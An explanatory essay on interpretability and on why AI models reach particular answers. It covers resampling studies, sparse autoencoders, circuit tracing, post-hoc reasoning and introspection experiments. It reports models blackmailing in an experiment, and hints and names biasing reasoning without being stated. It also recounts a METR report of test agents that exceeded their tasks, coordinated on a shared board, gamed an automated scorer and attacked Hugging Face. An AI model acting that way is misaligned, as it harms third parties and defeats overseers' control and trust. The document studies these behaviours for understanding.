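Adding a consideration to the chain of thought raises a related problem. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other runs barely changed how often the model blackmailed. Some of the sentences that the model itself produced, when the researchers regenerated the text from that point, reduced blackmail by up to 100%. If pasting in an ethical objection changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is indifferent to ethics. The model may have ignored the sentence because it didn't fit the text around it. But a sentence that the model wrote itself may also contain more than the objection, such as the beginning of a different plan.

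### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Sometimes a consideration affects the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions and tested the effect of a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, they picked one run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

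They then took the first sentence of the run's reasoning, put it after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, as each part of the reasoning pushed the model a little further towards the hinted answer. If the hint had worked through one decisive sentence, the share should have jumped when that sentence was added. The model didn't immediately correct the biased reasoning, even though the hint was gone.

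The rise is hard to interpret because all 40 runs had ended at the hinted answer, and the first half of almost any argument for B makes B more likely, whether or not a hint inspired it. The transplants are therefore good evidence that the hint affected the answer through the written reasoning, but weaker evidence of how the hint shaped that reasoning. A comparison across all the runs gives more direct evidence of how it did. The word "Wait", which often marks a second look at an earlier step, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

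Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their view, the model reasons its way to the answer, but the hint biases the choices it makes along the way, such as which fact to recall and whether to check it. They point out that hints usually fail to change the answer, which would be odd if the model started from the hinted answer and invented an argument for it.

If they are right, an explanation that lists every consideration in the text could be accurate and still leave out an important reason. The considerations led to the answer, but the professor's opinion, itself a reason to believe B, helped determine which of them came up. In the filing-cabinet example, early random draws determined whether the model thought about employers or lost keys. A hint changes the odds of such draws, so people can see its influence only by comparing many runs.

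### Which thoughts lead to an interview

Macar and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé came in four versions, identical except for a name and email address that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They selected eight prompts on which the answer varied from run to run, with an average yes rate of 46.3%.

Here they resampled many runs lightly instead of a few runs intensively. They generated 500 runs for each version of each résumé and regenerated the rest of the run only once from each sentence. Because a single continuation gives almost no information about one sentence's effect, they grouped similar sentences from different runs into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the change in the yes rate from just before a sentence to just after it. Unlike the KL divergence, this average shows whether a thought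 helped or hurt the candidate.

Among the sentences that strongly lowered the chance of an interview, one of the most common kinds called the candidate overqualified. Mentioning facts unrelated to the job often lowered it too, such as the candidate speaking both English and Spanish, which is little reason to reject an IT worker. Although 99% of the runs that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no, that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the answer.

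The study then compared the versions for Black women and White men, which had the largest gap in decisions. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview tended to appear more often for the Black women, but the correlation was only 0.25. A separate statistical analysis without resampling estimated that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

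So the name seems to have worked largely by changing how often the model raised ordinary-looking considerations. Suppose a model rejects a candidate as overqualified in 40% of runs, but in only 30% when the same résumé has a different name. "The system considered you overqualified" could faithfully explain any one of these rejections, and nothing in that run would reveal the bias.

Macar and colleagues chose the model and the eight prompts because the answers varied, which the method requires, so the prompts are not typical applications. If a model rejects a candidate every time, regenerating its reasoning will only produce more rejections, and the engineer would have to change the résumé to learn what the decision depended on.

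### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Runs diverged on a much larger scale outside a controlled study in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on security exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, describes the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought.

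Chance alone probably doesn't explain why about 58% of the agents joined, because they had different exercises, budgets and messages in front of them and ran at different times. Timing seems to explain a large part of the split. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack got going, over 90% joined, so at most about 50 of the roughly 500 agents that stayed out came from this group. Many of the others had presumably stopped running by then or arrived at another time, so they may never have faced the decision. Participation also jumped from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them reported an early success.

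The agents also ran on two models. METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Of the transcripts of agents that used the board, 1,074 are from the internal model and 122 are from Sol. By these rough figures, about 60% of the internal model's copies on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of Sol's. The gap could come from a difference between the models, or only from when their copies were on the board.

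To look for the agents' reasons, METR also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive the attackers expressed. They tagged 97 with an interest in the automated scorer that would grade the exercises, 89 with looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 with helping other agents or the group. METR did not have time to check these tags carefully. The tags describe what the attackers had in mind, but they don't cover the agents that didn't join. An interest in the scorer can explain why some agents joined and others didn't only if it was less common among those that didn't. Cheating the scorer was already a shared project on the board well before the attack.

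The reasons against joining have the same limitation. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. But many that joined had recognized that it was outside their task, and some had questioned whether it was ethical. One agent that joined wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So recognizing the problem was not enough to keep an agent out. The agent that declined may have read something the others hadn't, or it may have been as likely to join as they were and happened to generate an unusual sentence that led it to decline.

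Resampling could help separate these possibilities. An investigator would cut the transcript just before the agent called the activity malicious and regenerate the rest 100 times. If the agent joined the attack in 95 of the continuations, its original refusal was mostly luck. If it joined in only 5, something earlier in the transcript had already made it likely to refuse. METR could not do this with the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

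Even with access, the experiment would be harder than with a filing-cabinet request. The 100 cabinet runs didn't affect each other, so their random draws tended to balance out. On the board, hundreds of agents read what one agent posted, so a single random draw could change the odds for all of them. A full replay would have to include the other agents, and the 700 decisions to join are closer to one large event than to 700 independent samples.

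The record contains a few accidental repetitions. The agent that set up the main board didn't know that others had started one about five hours earlier. Two agents introduced personal mailboxes a few hours apart, and METR believes the second did not copy the first. We wouldn't expect to see two boards if starting one required a rare chance event. These repetitions suggest that agents in this situation would probably have found some way to communicate in most replays. There is no such evidence about the attack, which may have depended more on one agent's discovery.

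METR relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because there was so much text. It found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and says this may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. An answer would give the causal history of the agents' reasons, which could explain why so many were willing to join, but probably not why one agent stayed out.

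### From a 30% chance to a refusal

Suppose the engineer finally resamples one refused filing-cabinet run at several points.

| Point in the run | Chance of refusal |
| --- | --- |
| Before the first sentence | 30% |
| After "The cabinet may belong to an employer." | 90% |
| After "Still, people lose keys all the time." | 75% |
| After "I should decline." | 99% |

The sentence about employers produced the largest change, and it states a reason to refuse. This explains this run much better than the fact that 30% of such requests end in refusal, because it shows which thought made the difference and that the thought about lost keys favoured complying.

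But the engineer could not have predicted the rise to 90% from the prompt. At every cut, the current chance of refusal is the average of the chances after each possible continuation, weighted by how likely that continuation is, so the possible rises and falls average to zero. The current figure already accounts for the prompt, the network and the text so far.

Dividing the run into smaller steps doesn't change this. The engineer could find that most of the rise in the chance of refusal came with the word "employer", but the chance just before that word would again be an average over the words that could have come next. Resampling can show that the thought about employers raised the chance of refusal by 60 percentage points in this run, but not why the software sampled that thought here.

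## What interpretability tools leave unexplained inside the network

Resampling can find the sentence that raised the chance of refusal, but it doesn't show how the network computed its probabilities. An engineer has to examine the calculation itself to learn that. Anyone who has the weights can repeat every multiplication behind the score for "I", but there are billions of these multiplications, and any summary short enough to read leaves something out.

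This residual does not come from random sampling. Apart from rounding, the scores for the first token are the same in all 100 runs of the filing-cabinet request, so anything a tool misses about those scores is missing from the explanation of every run. Sampling limits how well anyone can predict a refusal from the prompt, but it doesn't limit how fully the scores can be explained.

### Activity as a sum of features

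As a network processes a token, each layer produces a few thousand activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common theory is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to spread each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to untangle this mixture. Apart from a constant, it rewrites the list of activations $x$ as a sum:

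$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m + \varepsilon$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature at this token. There may be tens of thousands of features or more, but typically only a few dozen have a strength above zero at any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is strong. At the word "cabinet" in Ana's message, for example, the active features might include one for locks and one for office furniture.

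The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the error, the part of the activity that the features do not reproduce. Training is designed to keep both the error and the number of active features small. These aims conflict because using more features would reduce the error but make the list harder to read.

The usual measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

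Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction from the features, $\bar{x}$ is the average activity over many texts, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the activity is typically 10 away from its average and the reconstruction misses it by 3, the unexplained fraction is 9/100, or 9%. Because the formula squares the distances, 9% unexplained means the error is 30% of the activity's typical distance from its average.

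A small error can change the whole response when two tokens have close scores. Suppose the network gives "You" a score of 2.0 and "I" a score of 1.9, and 0.2 of the score for "You" comes from the error term. The features alone would give "You" only 1.8, putting "I" ahead. Under greedy decoding, the full network would start with "You" and help, while the features alone would start with "I" and refuse. The error has a much smaller effect at temperature 1. If these are the only two likely tokens, leaving it out lowers the chance of "You" from 52.5% to 47.5% and, with the continuations from the earlier example, raises the chance of refusal from 29% to 31%.

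### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of a network's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They call this error dark matter. They used existing autoencoders for three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each, they fitted a weighted sum of the original activations to predict the error, using 150,000 examples, and tested it on another 97,000.

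The error depends entirely on the activations, so some formula had to predict it, but a simple one did surprisingly well. It typically accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Predicting the whole error vector was harder. The share of variation explained ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder, and was about half overall. Large autoencoders also tended to perform poorly on the same tokens as small ones.

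An engineer can predict where an autoencoder will do badly without knowing which concepts it has missed. The prediction comes from a weighted sum, and its millions of weights have no labels.

Engels and colleagues then compared autoencoders with different numbers of features. Adding features reduced the total error, but in the middle layers nearly all of the improvement came from the part of the error that a weighted sum can predict. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in those layers as a share of the variance when the number of active features was held fixed. It fell slightly at other layers. If the trend in the middle layers continues beyond the sizes tested, adding features will never remove the nonlinear error there.

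The nonlinear error also seems to differ in kind from the rest of the error. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. A better method of choosing feature strengths reduced the total error but barely changed the nonlinear part. Replacing the network's activations with the reconstruction made the network worse at predicting text, and both parts of the error contributed to this roughly in proportion to their size.

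### Tracing one prediction

A list of features describes the activity at one point in the network, but an explanation of a score also has to show how earlier features led to later ones. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a tool for this. They used a transcoder to replace the parts of a network that process information within each token. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what those parts do instead of describing their activity. They call the resulting network a replacement model.

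For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% probability, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Small errors in early layers also grew as they passed through later layers.

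To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing activity back by inserting an error node wherever the transcoder is wrong. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, at the values they had in the original model. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. The error nodes supply whatever the features lack, so this match isn't evidence of understanding. Error nodes also "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. Nothing in the explanation leads to them, and nobody can say what they represent.

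The tool draws a graph in which arrows show how strongly each node affects the others. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or from the words of the prompt, weighted toward nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node.

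Suppose the prompt affects one feature, that feature affects a second, and the second affects the output. If 20% of the input at each of the three steps comes from an error node, the completeness score is 0.80. But the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, so almost half of the influence on the output starts in error nodes. For one real prompt reported by Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

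The full graphs are too large to read, so they remove the less important nodes, which then count as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the scores were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Some graphs look very much like reasoning. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph led from Dallas to features for Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to features that promote "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The fact that Dallas is in Texas is a reason to believe the answer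 is Austin, and the researchers found something in the model that stands for that fact and changed the output by changing it.

The tool could not explain one refusal. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the tool could not trace what had activated those features. If Ana's message had been as unusual, an engineer could have told her only that the model's refusal features were active, which adds little to the fact that it refused.

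Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This is a rough estimate by the tool's own builders, based on prompts they chose. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic gives the same warning in its summary for general readers, and says it applies even to short, simple prompts.

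### Testing whether an explanation is enough

A graph can be easy to follow and still leave out most of what matters. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a way to test for this. The test is based on the idea that any explanation of a network implies that some activations could be different without affecting its behaviour. It swaps in different values for those activations and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

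Suppose the proposed explanation is that one group of neurons in the filing-cabinet model records whether a message leaves ownership open, and that nothing else affects whether the model refuses. To test this, the engineer runs the network on Ana's message but replaces that group's activations with those from another message that leaves ownership open, perhaps one about a garden shed. The supposedly irrelevant neurons all get activations from random messages. If the explanation is right, the chance of refusal should stay at 30%. If the chance moves towards 25%, the average for all messages, the explanation has missed something.

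Researchers often report the result as the share of the network's performance that survives:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts. For example, the intact network might have a loss of 1.0. If swapping everything at random raises the loss to 3.0, and swapping only what the explanation allows raises it to 1.5, then the explanation recovers 75% of the difference between 3.0 and 1.0. Economists' completeness measure has the same form.

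A useless explanation can also get a perfect score. If it claims that every activation matters, the test can't swap any of them, so the network behaves exactly as before. A good score therefore means more when the explanation makes specific claims. Redwood Research applied the test to explanations of how a small language model continues repeated text and how another small network checks whether brackets balance. Both tasks are much simpler than deciding whether to refuse a request.

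How well an explanation does when tested can depend on how the engineer disables the rest of the network. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a component that always produces the same nonzero value on a task. Setting it to zero may ruin the network's performance, but replacing its activations with those from another input changes nothing, because they are the same. An explanation that leaves this component out would therefore do badly on the first test and very well on the second.

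An explanation's average score can also be misleading. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* tested an explanation of how Gemma-2 2B chooses verb forms in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which needs a plural verb next. The explanation used about 1,000 nodes and recovered 83% of performance on average. But the score divides by a difference that is close to zero when the model is unsure, which produced some extreme values. On sentences where the model was confident, the average fell to 53%, and the explanation either worked well or failed almost completely, each about half the time. The average therefore doesn't show whether the explanation accounts for the model's verb choice in a particular sentence.

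### Where the remainder might come from

A poor score could mean that the tool is imperfect, that the network's calculation has no short description, or that a description exists but contains nothing we would call a reason. Different parts of what the tool leaves unexplained may have different causes.

There is strong evidence that the tools are partly responsible for what remains unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues analyzed their example prompt with a simpler transcoder, whose features each affect only a single layer, the replacement score fell from 0.61 to 0.37. The network was the same, so the difference must come from the tool. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that removing certain error terms destroyed the Gemma model's ability to choose the right verb form, but that restoring a small group of features in later layers repaired it. Some of the error may therefore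 be an early version of information that later layers represent more clearly. These results are preliminary, and the same post says that the error "might even be irreducible".

Another known gap is why a model attends to one part of its input rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. It answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for the letter B in the question, but didn't show why the model attended to that letter. When the researchers looked further, they found features that were active on correct answers and played a crucial role. Someone who saw only the graph might conclude that the model had picked a letter without considering the dates. An explanation that seems to contain no reason may therefore just be incomplete.

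It is harder to show that a calculation has no short description. The persistent nonlinear error is some evidence, but only about descriptions that are sums of a few features. The acronym graph provides more direct evidence. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raised its completeness score by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 added only 0.04. A few dozen nodes accounted for most of what the tool could explain, and many others each accounted for a little of the rest. Larger transcoders also tend to have narrower features, so reducing the error can make the description longer. Ameisen and colleagues found 12 prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all of them.

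A description can also be shorter if it has to cover less of the output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched several models for the small part of the network that best reproduces its full output. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens, so those probabilities could be nearly all that matters when the next token is sampled. But people may not understand how even a small part of a network works.

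Some behaviour would lack a reason even if the tools were perfect. When GPT-4o chooses between two options it values similarly, it picks "A" regardless of which option comes first, and adding a blank line to a question can change a model's answer. These effects have causes inside the network, and a complete graph would presumably trace them to the position of an option or to the blank line, but neither counts in favour of the answer. The evidence that some behaviour lacks a reason comes mostly from behavioural experiments, because the graphs are still too incomplete to show that no reason was involved.

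Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. This view is more hopeful about whether descriptions exist, but the explanations they mean are causal mechanisms. The habit of picking "A" could have a good explanation in that sense. Even reasons vectors don't show that a network treats anything as a reason.

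### Whether to aim for a complete account

Researchers disagree about whether to keep working on what remains unexplained. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and measuring progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only if those fail.

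Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind made this change partly because simple methods had worked well. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites research by Anthropic on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, in which steering (pushing the network's activations in a chosen direction) was more effective than more complex methods. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) similarly argues that the field should judge its findings by whether they help people make concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

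Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations. Gao argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. One recent advance he mentions is circuit sparsity, which trains networks to use few connections so that their calculations are easier to follow. This work shows that some networks can have short descriptions, but an engineer explaining an ordinary model still has to work with a network that wasn't trained this way.

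Others object to how the pragmatic approach measures success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that interpretability methods take a lot of resources and have to compete with methods that ignore the network's internals. The research that survives will be whatever does well on the test task, even if nobody understands the model any better. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's or Darwin's. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that complete understanding might guarantee, for example, that an AI system is reporting its beliefs honestly, and asks what the pragmatic approach could offer instead.

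*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides are partly right and proposes training other AI systems to do the interpreting. This might work for graphs that are too large for people to interpret, but somebody would then have to check the interpreter. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises this problem for existing methods that turn activations into written descriptions, which can describe thoughts the model never had.

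A graph can also be useful without anyone reading it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, presented at a 2026 conference, trained a classifier to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning from the structure of its graphs. The structure was highly predictive of errors, though the patterns differed between kinds of task. This succeeds by the pragmatic standard, but knowing that a step is probably wrong doesn't explain why the model took it.

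Both approaches can help explain a refusal. If Ana asks whether doubt about ownership mattered, the engineer can add a sentence about ownership, or strengthen and weaken the relevant features, and see whether the chance of refusal changes. Neither test requires a complete account of the network. But if she asks whether anything else mattered, simple tests can rule out only the influences that somebody thought to test. The case for a complete account is strongest for influences that nobody has thought of, like the snow behind the wolves.

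### Scores and the draw

*circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of Anthropic's tool, calculates how features, error nodes and the words of the prompt affect the score of each possible next token. Even a complete graph of these effects would leave out the next step, in which software uses the scores to draw a token.

Each graph also covers only one token, so an answer of 100 tokens needs 100 graphs. None of them shows the 30% chance of refusal. It would make sense to resample first, find the few tokens where the chance of refusal changes sharply, and trace the scores at those tokens.

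Suppose the filing-cabinet model's chain of thought opens with "The" in 30 of 100 runs, which usually leads to an answer about employers, and with "People" in the other 70, which usually leads to one about lost keys. A perfect graph for that first token might show that "filing cabinet" activated features for offices, which raised the score for "The". This would explain why "The" had a 30% chance. But the graph would be identical in the 70 runs where the software drew "People", so it wouldn't explain why a particular run opened with one word rather than the other.

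## Whether a model's own account of its reasons can fill the gap

An engineer can resample a refusal and trace the scores behind it, but Ana is more likely to ask the model why it refused. Suppose it answers that the cabinet may belong to somebody else. Another user, who sent the same message and got instructions, asks why the model helped and is told that people often lose their keys. Both answers make sense, but the model doesn't mention in either that the same message often gets the opposite response.

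The network could not have reported the random numbers, because after each draw it receives the chosen token but not the number that selected it. That number is lost unless the software records it.

The model's explanation is also a sampled output. If Ana regenerated it 100 times, she might get 80 answers about ownership and 20 about the privacy of other people's files. But only one series of events led to the refusal, so each answer describes at best part of that series, and which part it describes depends partly on chance.

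### Reasons that come after the answer

Turpin and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that a chain of thought often misrepresents the computation behind the answer. In the recent hint study by Macar and colleagues, for example, a professor's opinion swayed the answer through reasoning that never mentioned the professor. Stated reasons can also mislead if the model writes them when its answer is already settled.

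Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for the point where the answer settles. They let a model finish its chain of thought, then went back to the end of each sentence, closed the reasoning there and made the model answer at once. This gives a series of answers, from $A_0$ with no reasoning to $A_n$ with all of it. The last change comes just after

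$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

Suppose the filing-cabinet model would help if stopped before or just after its first sentence, but would refuse if stopped after the second, third or fourth. Then $t^*$ is 1, the second sentence made the last change to the decision, and the third and fourth did not change the decision.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer at some point in only 32% of questions on average. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. But the results differed greatly between tasks. The last column ignores changes that the model soon reversed.

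| Task | Answer changed at least once | Same, ignoring brief changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41% | 33% |
| Maths problems | 81% | 77% |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 37% |
| Choosing a software tool | 2% | 1% |

Reasoning almost never changed the choice of tool, but it usually changed the answer in maths. On three harder sets of questions, Datta and colleagues found that about 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the answer last changed.

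The paper's title claims more than this method can show. A forced answer is the answer the model would output if it had to stop reasoning, which is not the same as a decision. A doctor might say "flu" if pressed after a minute, then spend ten more minutes on checks that could have changed the diagnosis but didn't. Those checks help justify the diagnosis and explain why it stood. The network may also have responded to a consideration in the prompt before writing about it. In that case the written reason would be accurate, even though writing it down didn't affect the answer.

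If a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, the random draws within that reasoning probably didn't decide the answer. Chance therefore likely matters most in some of the cases where the answer changes during the reasoning. But this test covers one chain of thought at a time, and only repeated runs can show how often the same question gets a different answer.

### A word the model did not choose

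When the software draws an unlikely token, the network has to continue from a word it gave little probability. Researchers can create an extreme version of this by choosing the word themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Lindsey asked several Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, and filled in their answer with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether they had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

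A model could work this out by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" doesn't fit. To test whether it also uses its earlier activity, Lindsey added a pattern representing bread to the network's activations as it read the sentence, before the forced word. The pattern was the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread, minus the average for 100 other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant the word.

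Lindsey ran this experiment on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. One planted the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the pattern's content mattered and not just the interference. The other planted the right pattern later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, and didn't have the same effect. So the model's answer depended partly on what the network had been computing before the word appeared.

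When the model accepted the forced word, it also invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one case the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it. The model's claim to have meant the word did have a real basis in the network, because Lindsey had put one there. A model can therefore be responding to something real when it says "I meant that" and still be wrong about why.

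Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice planted text in a similar test. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then planted text that argued for the other option and asked the model whether anyone had inserted part of its side of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written itself. The table shows approximate results when the planted text was part of the model's reasoning.

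| | Went back to its usual preference | Kept to the planted preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said that someone had inserted text | 24% | 11% |
| Said that the text was its own | 25% | 40% |

In a quarter of the cases, the model abandoned the planted argument but claimed to have written it. Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers asked, and rose to 95% with the most effective method. Smaller models can be unreliable too. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) reports that, in a less benign setting, ten open models claimed on average to have intended about a quarter of the responses that someone else had started for them.

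### Replications and doubts

The closest follow-up to the forced-word experiment is *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026). It shares an author with the original, so it isn't fully independent, but it used an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers asked the model to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model had to finish the answer and then report whether somebody else had written the beginning. In five subject areas, including food and sport, it gave a probability of 56% to 99% that somebody had.

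The researchers then replaced the network's stored activity for the user's message with the activity a request about haggis would have produced. The probability fell below 1% in four of the five areas and to 16% in the other. In the reverse test, the model had freely chosen a food, and when the researchers swapped in the activity for a request about haggis, it disowned its answer. They could produce this mistake in all eight areas they tried.

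The swap worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. They conclude that the model makes the comparison only when it needs to report on it. So the model doesn't seem to record, as it writes, which words it intended. Ana's question about the refusal would start a new calculation, which can go wrong even though the refusal is already complete.

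Other replications concern a different experiment, in which Lindsey planted a concept in a model and asked it directly whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with essentially no false alarms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports similar detection in Qwen and Llama models across 821 concepts, with no false alarms in 80 controls, but the models often named the wrong concept. *Latent Introspection* describes a Qwen model whose answers denied any injection, although its inner layers showed clear signs of detecting one. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

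Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that these models may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations alone and used an unusual prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injected thought in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold could also be accurate without counting as self-knowledge.

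This objection is weaker against the forced-word experiment, where planting "bread" changed the answer because it matched the forced word. But a match isn't a reason either, and Lindsey suggests the simplest mechanism would be a check on how likely the word was, given the network's earlier activity.

If that is how it works, the check can't help with Ana's refusal. "Bread" was a very improbable answer, but her message had a 30% chance of getting a refusal and a 70% chance of getting instructions. Both outcomes fit the earlier activity fairly well, so the model would probably say it had meant to refuse in the 30 runs and to help in the other 70. These claims would be true in the sense that the network had given each answer a substantial probability, but they wouldn't explain why one answer came up rather than the other.

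### Whether a model can estimate its own luck

A more informative reply to Ana would be that the model had been undecided and could have answered either way. To give that reply honestly, the model would need some information about how random its outputs are, which depends partly on the sampling temperature.

It could try to infer the temperature from its own text. In the earlier example with three tokens, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. Suppose a text contains 20 such choices, of which 13 are A, 5 are B and 2 are C. Using the unrounded probabilities, the text is

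$$\left(\frac{0.665}{0.867}\right)^{13} \left(\frac{0.245}{0.117}\right)^{5} \left(\frac{0.0900}{0.0159}\right)^{2} \approx 41$$

times as likely at temperature 1 as at 0.5. A model that could recall its own scores would have good evidence that the temperature was nearer 1. Without the scores, it could still notice that its prose was unusually wild or unusually flat.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a model is introspecting when it correctly guesses its sampling temperature from text it has written. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, whose definition Lindsey quotes, require that the model accurately report an internal state or mechanism, and that a causal process link that state or mechanism to the report. The guess seems to qualify, because the temperature affects the text and the text affects the guess. Song and colleagues object that this definition includes conclusions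 anybody could draw by reading the transcript. They require a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Lindsey agrees with them, and also requires that the internal state influence the report without passing through the model's earlier outputs.

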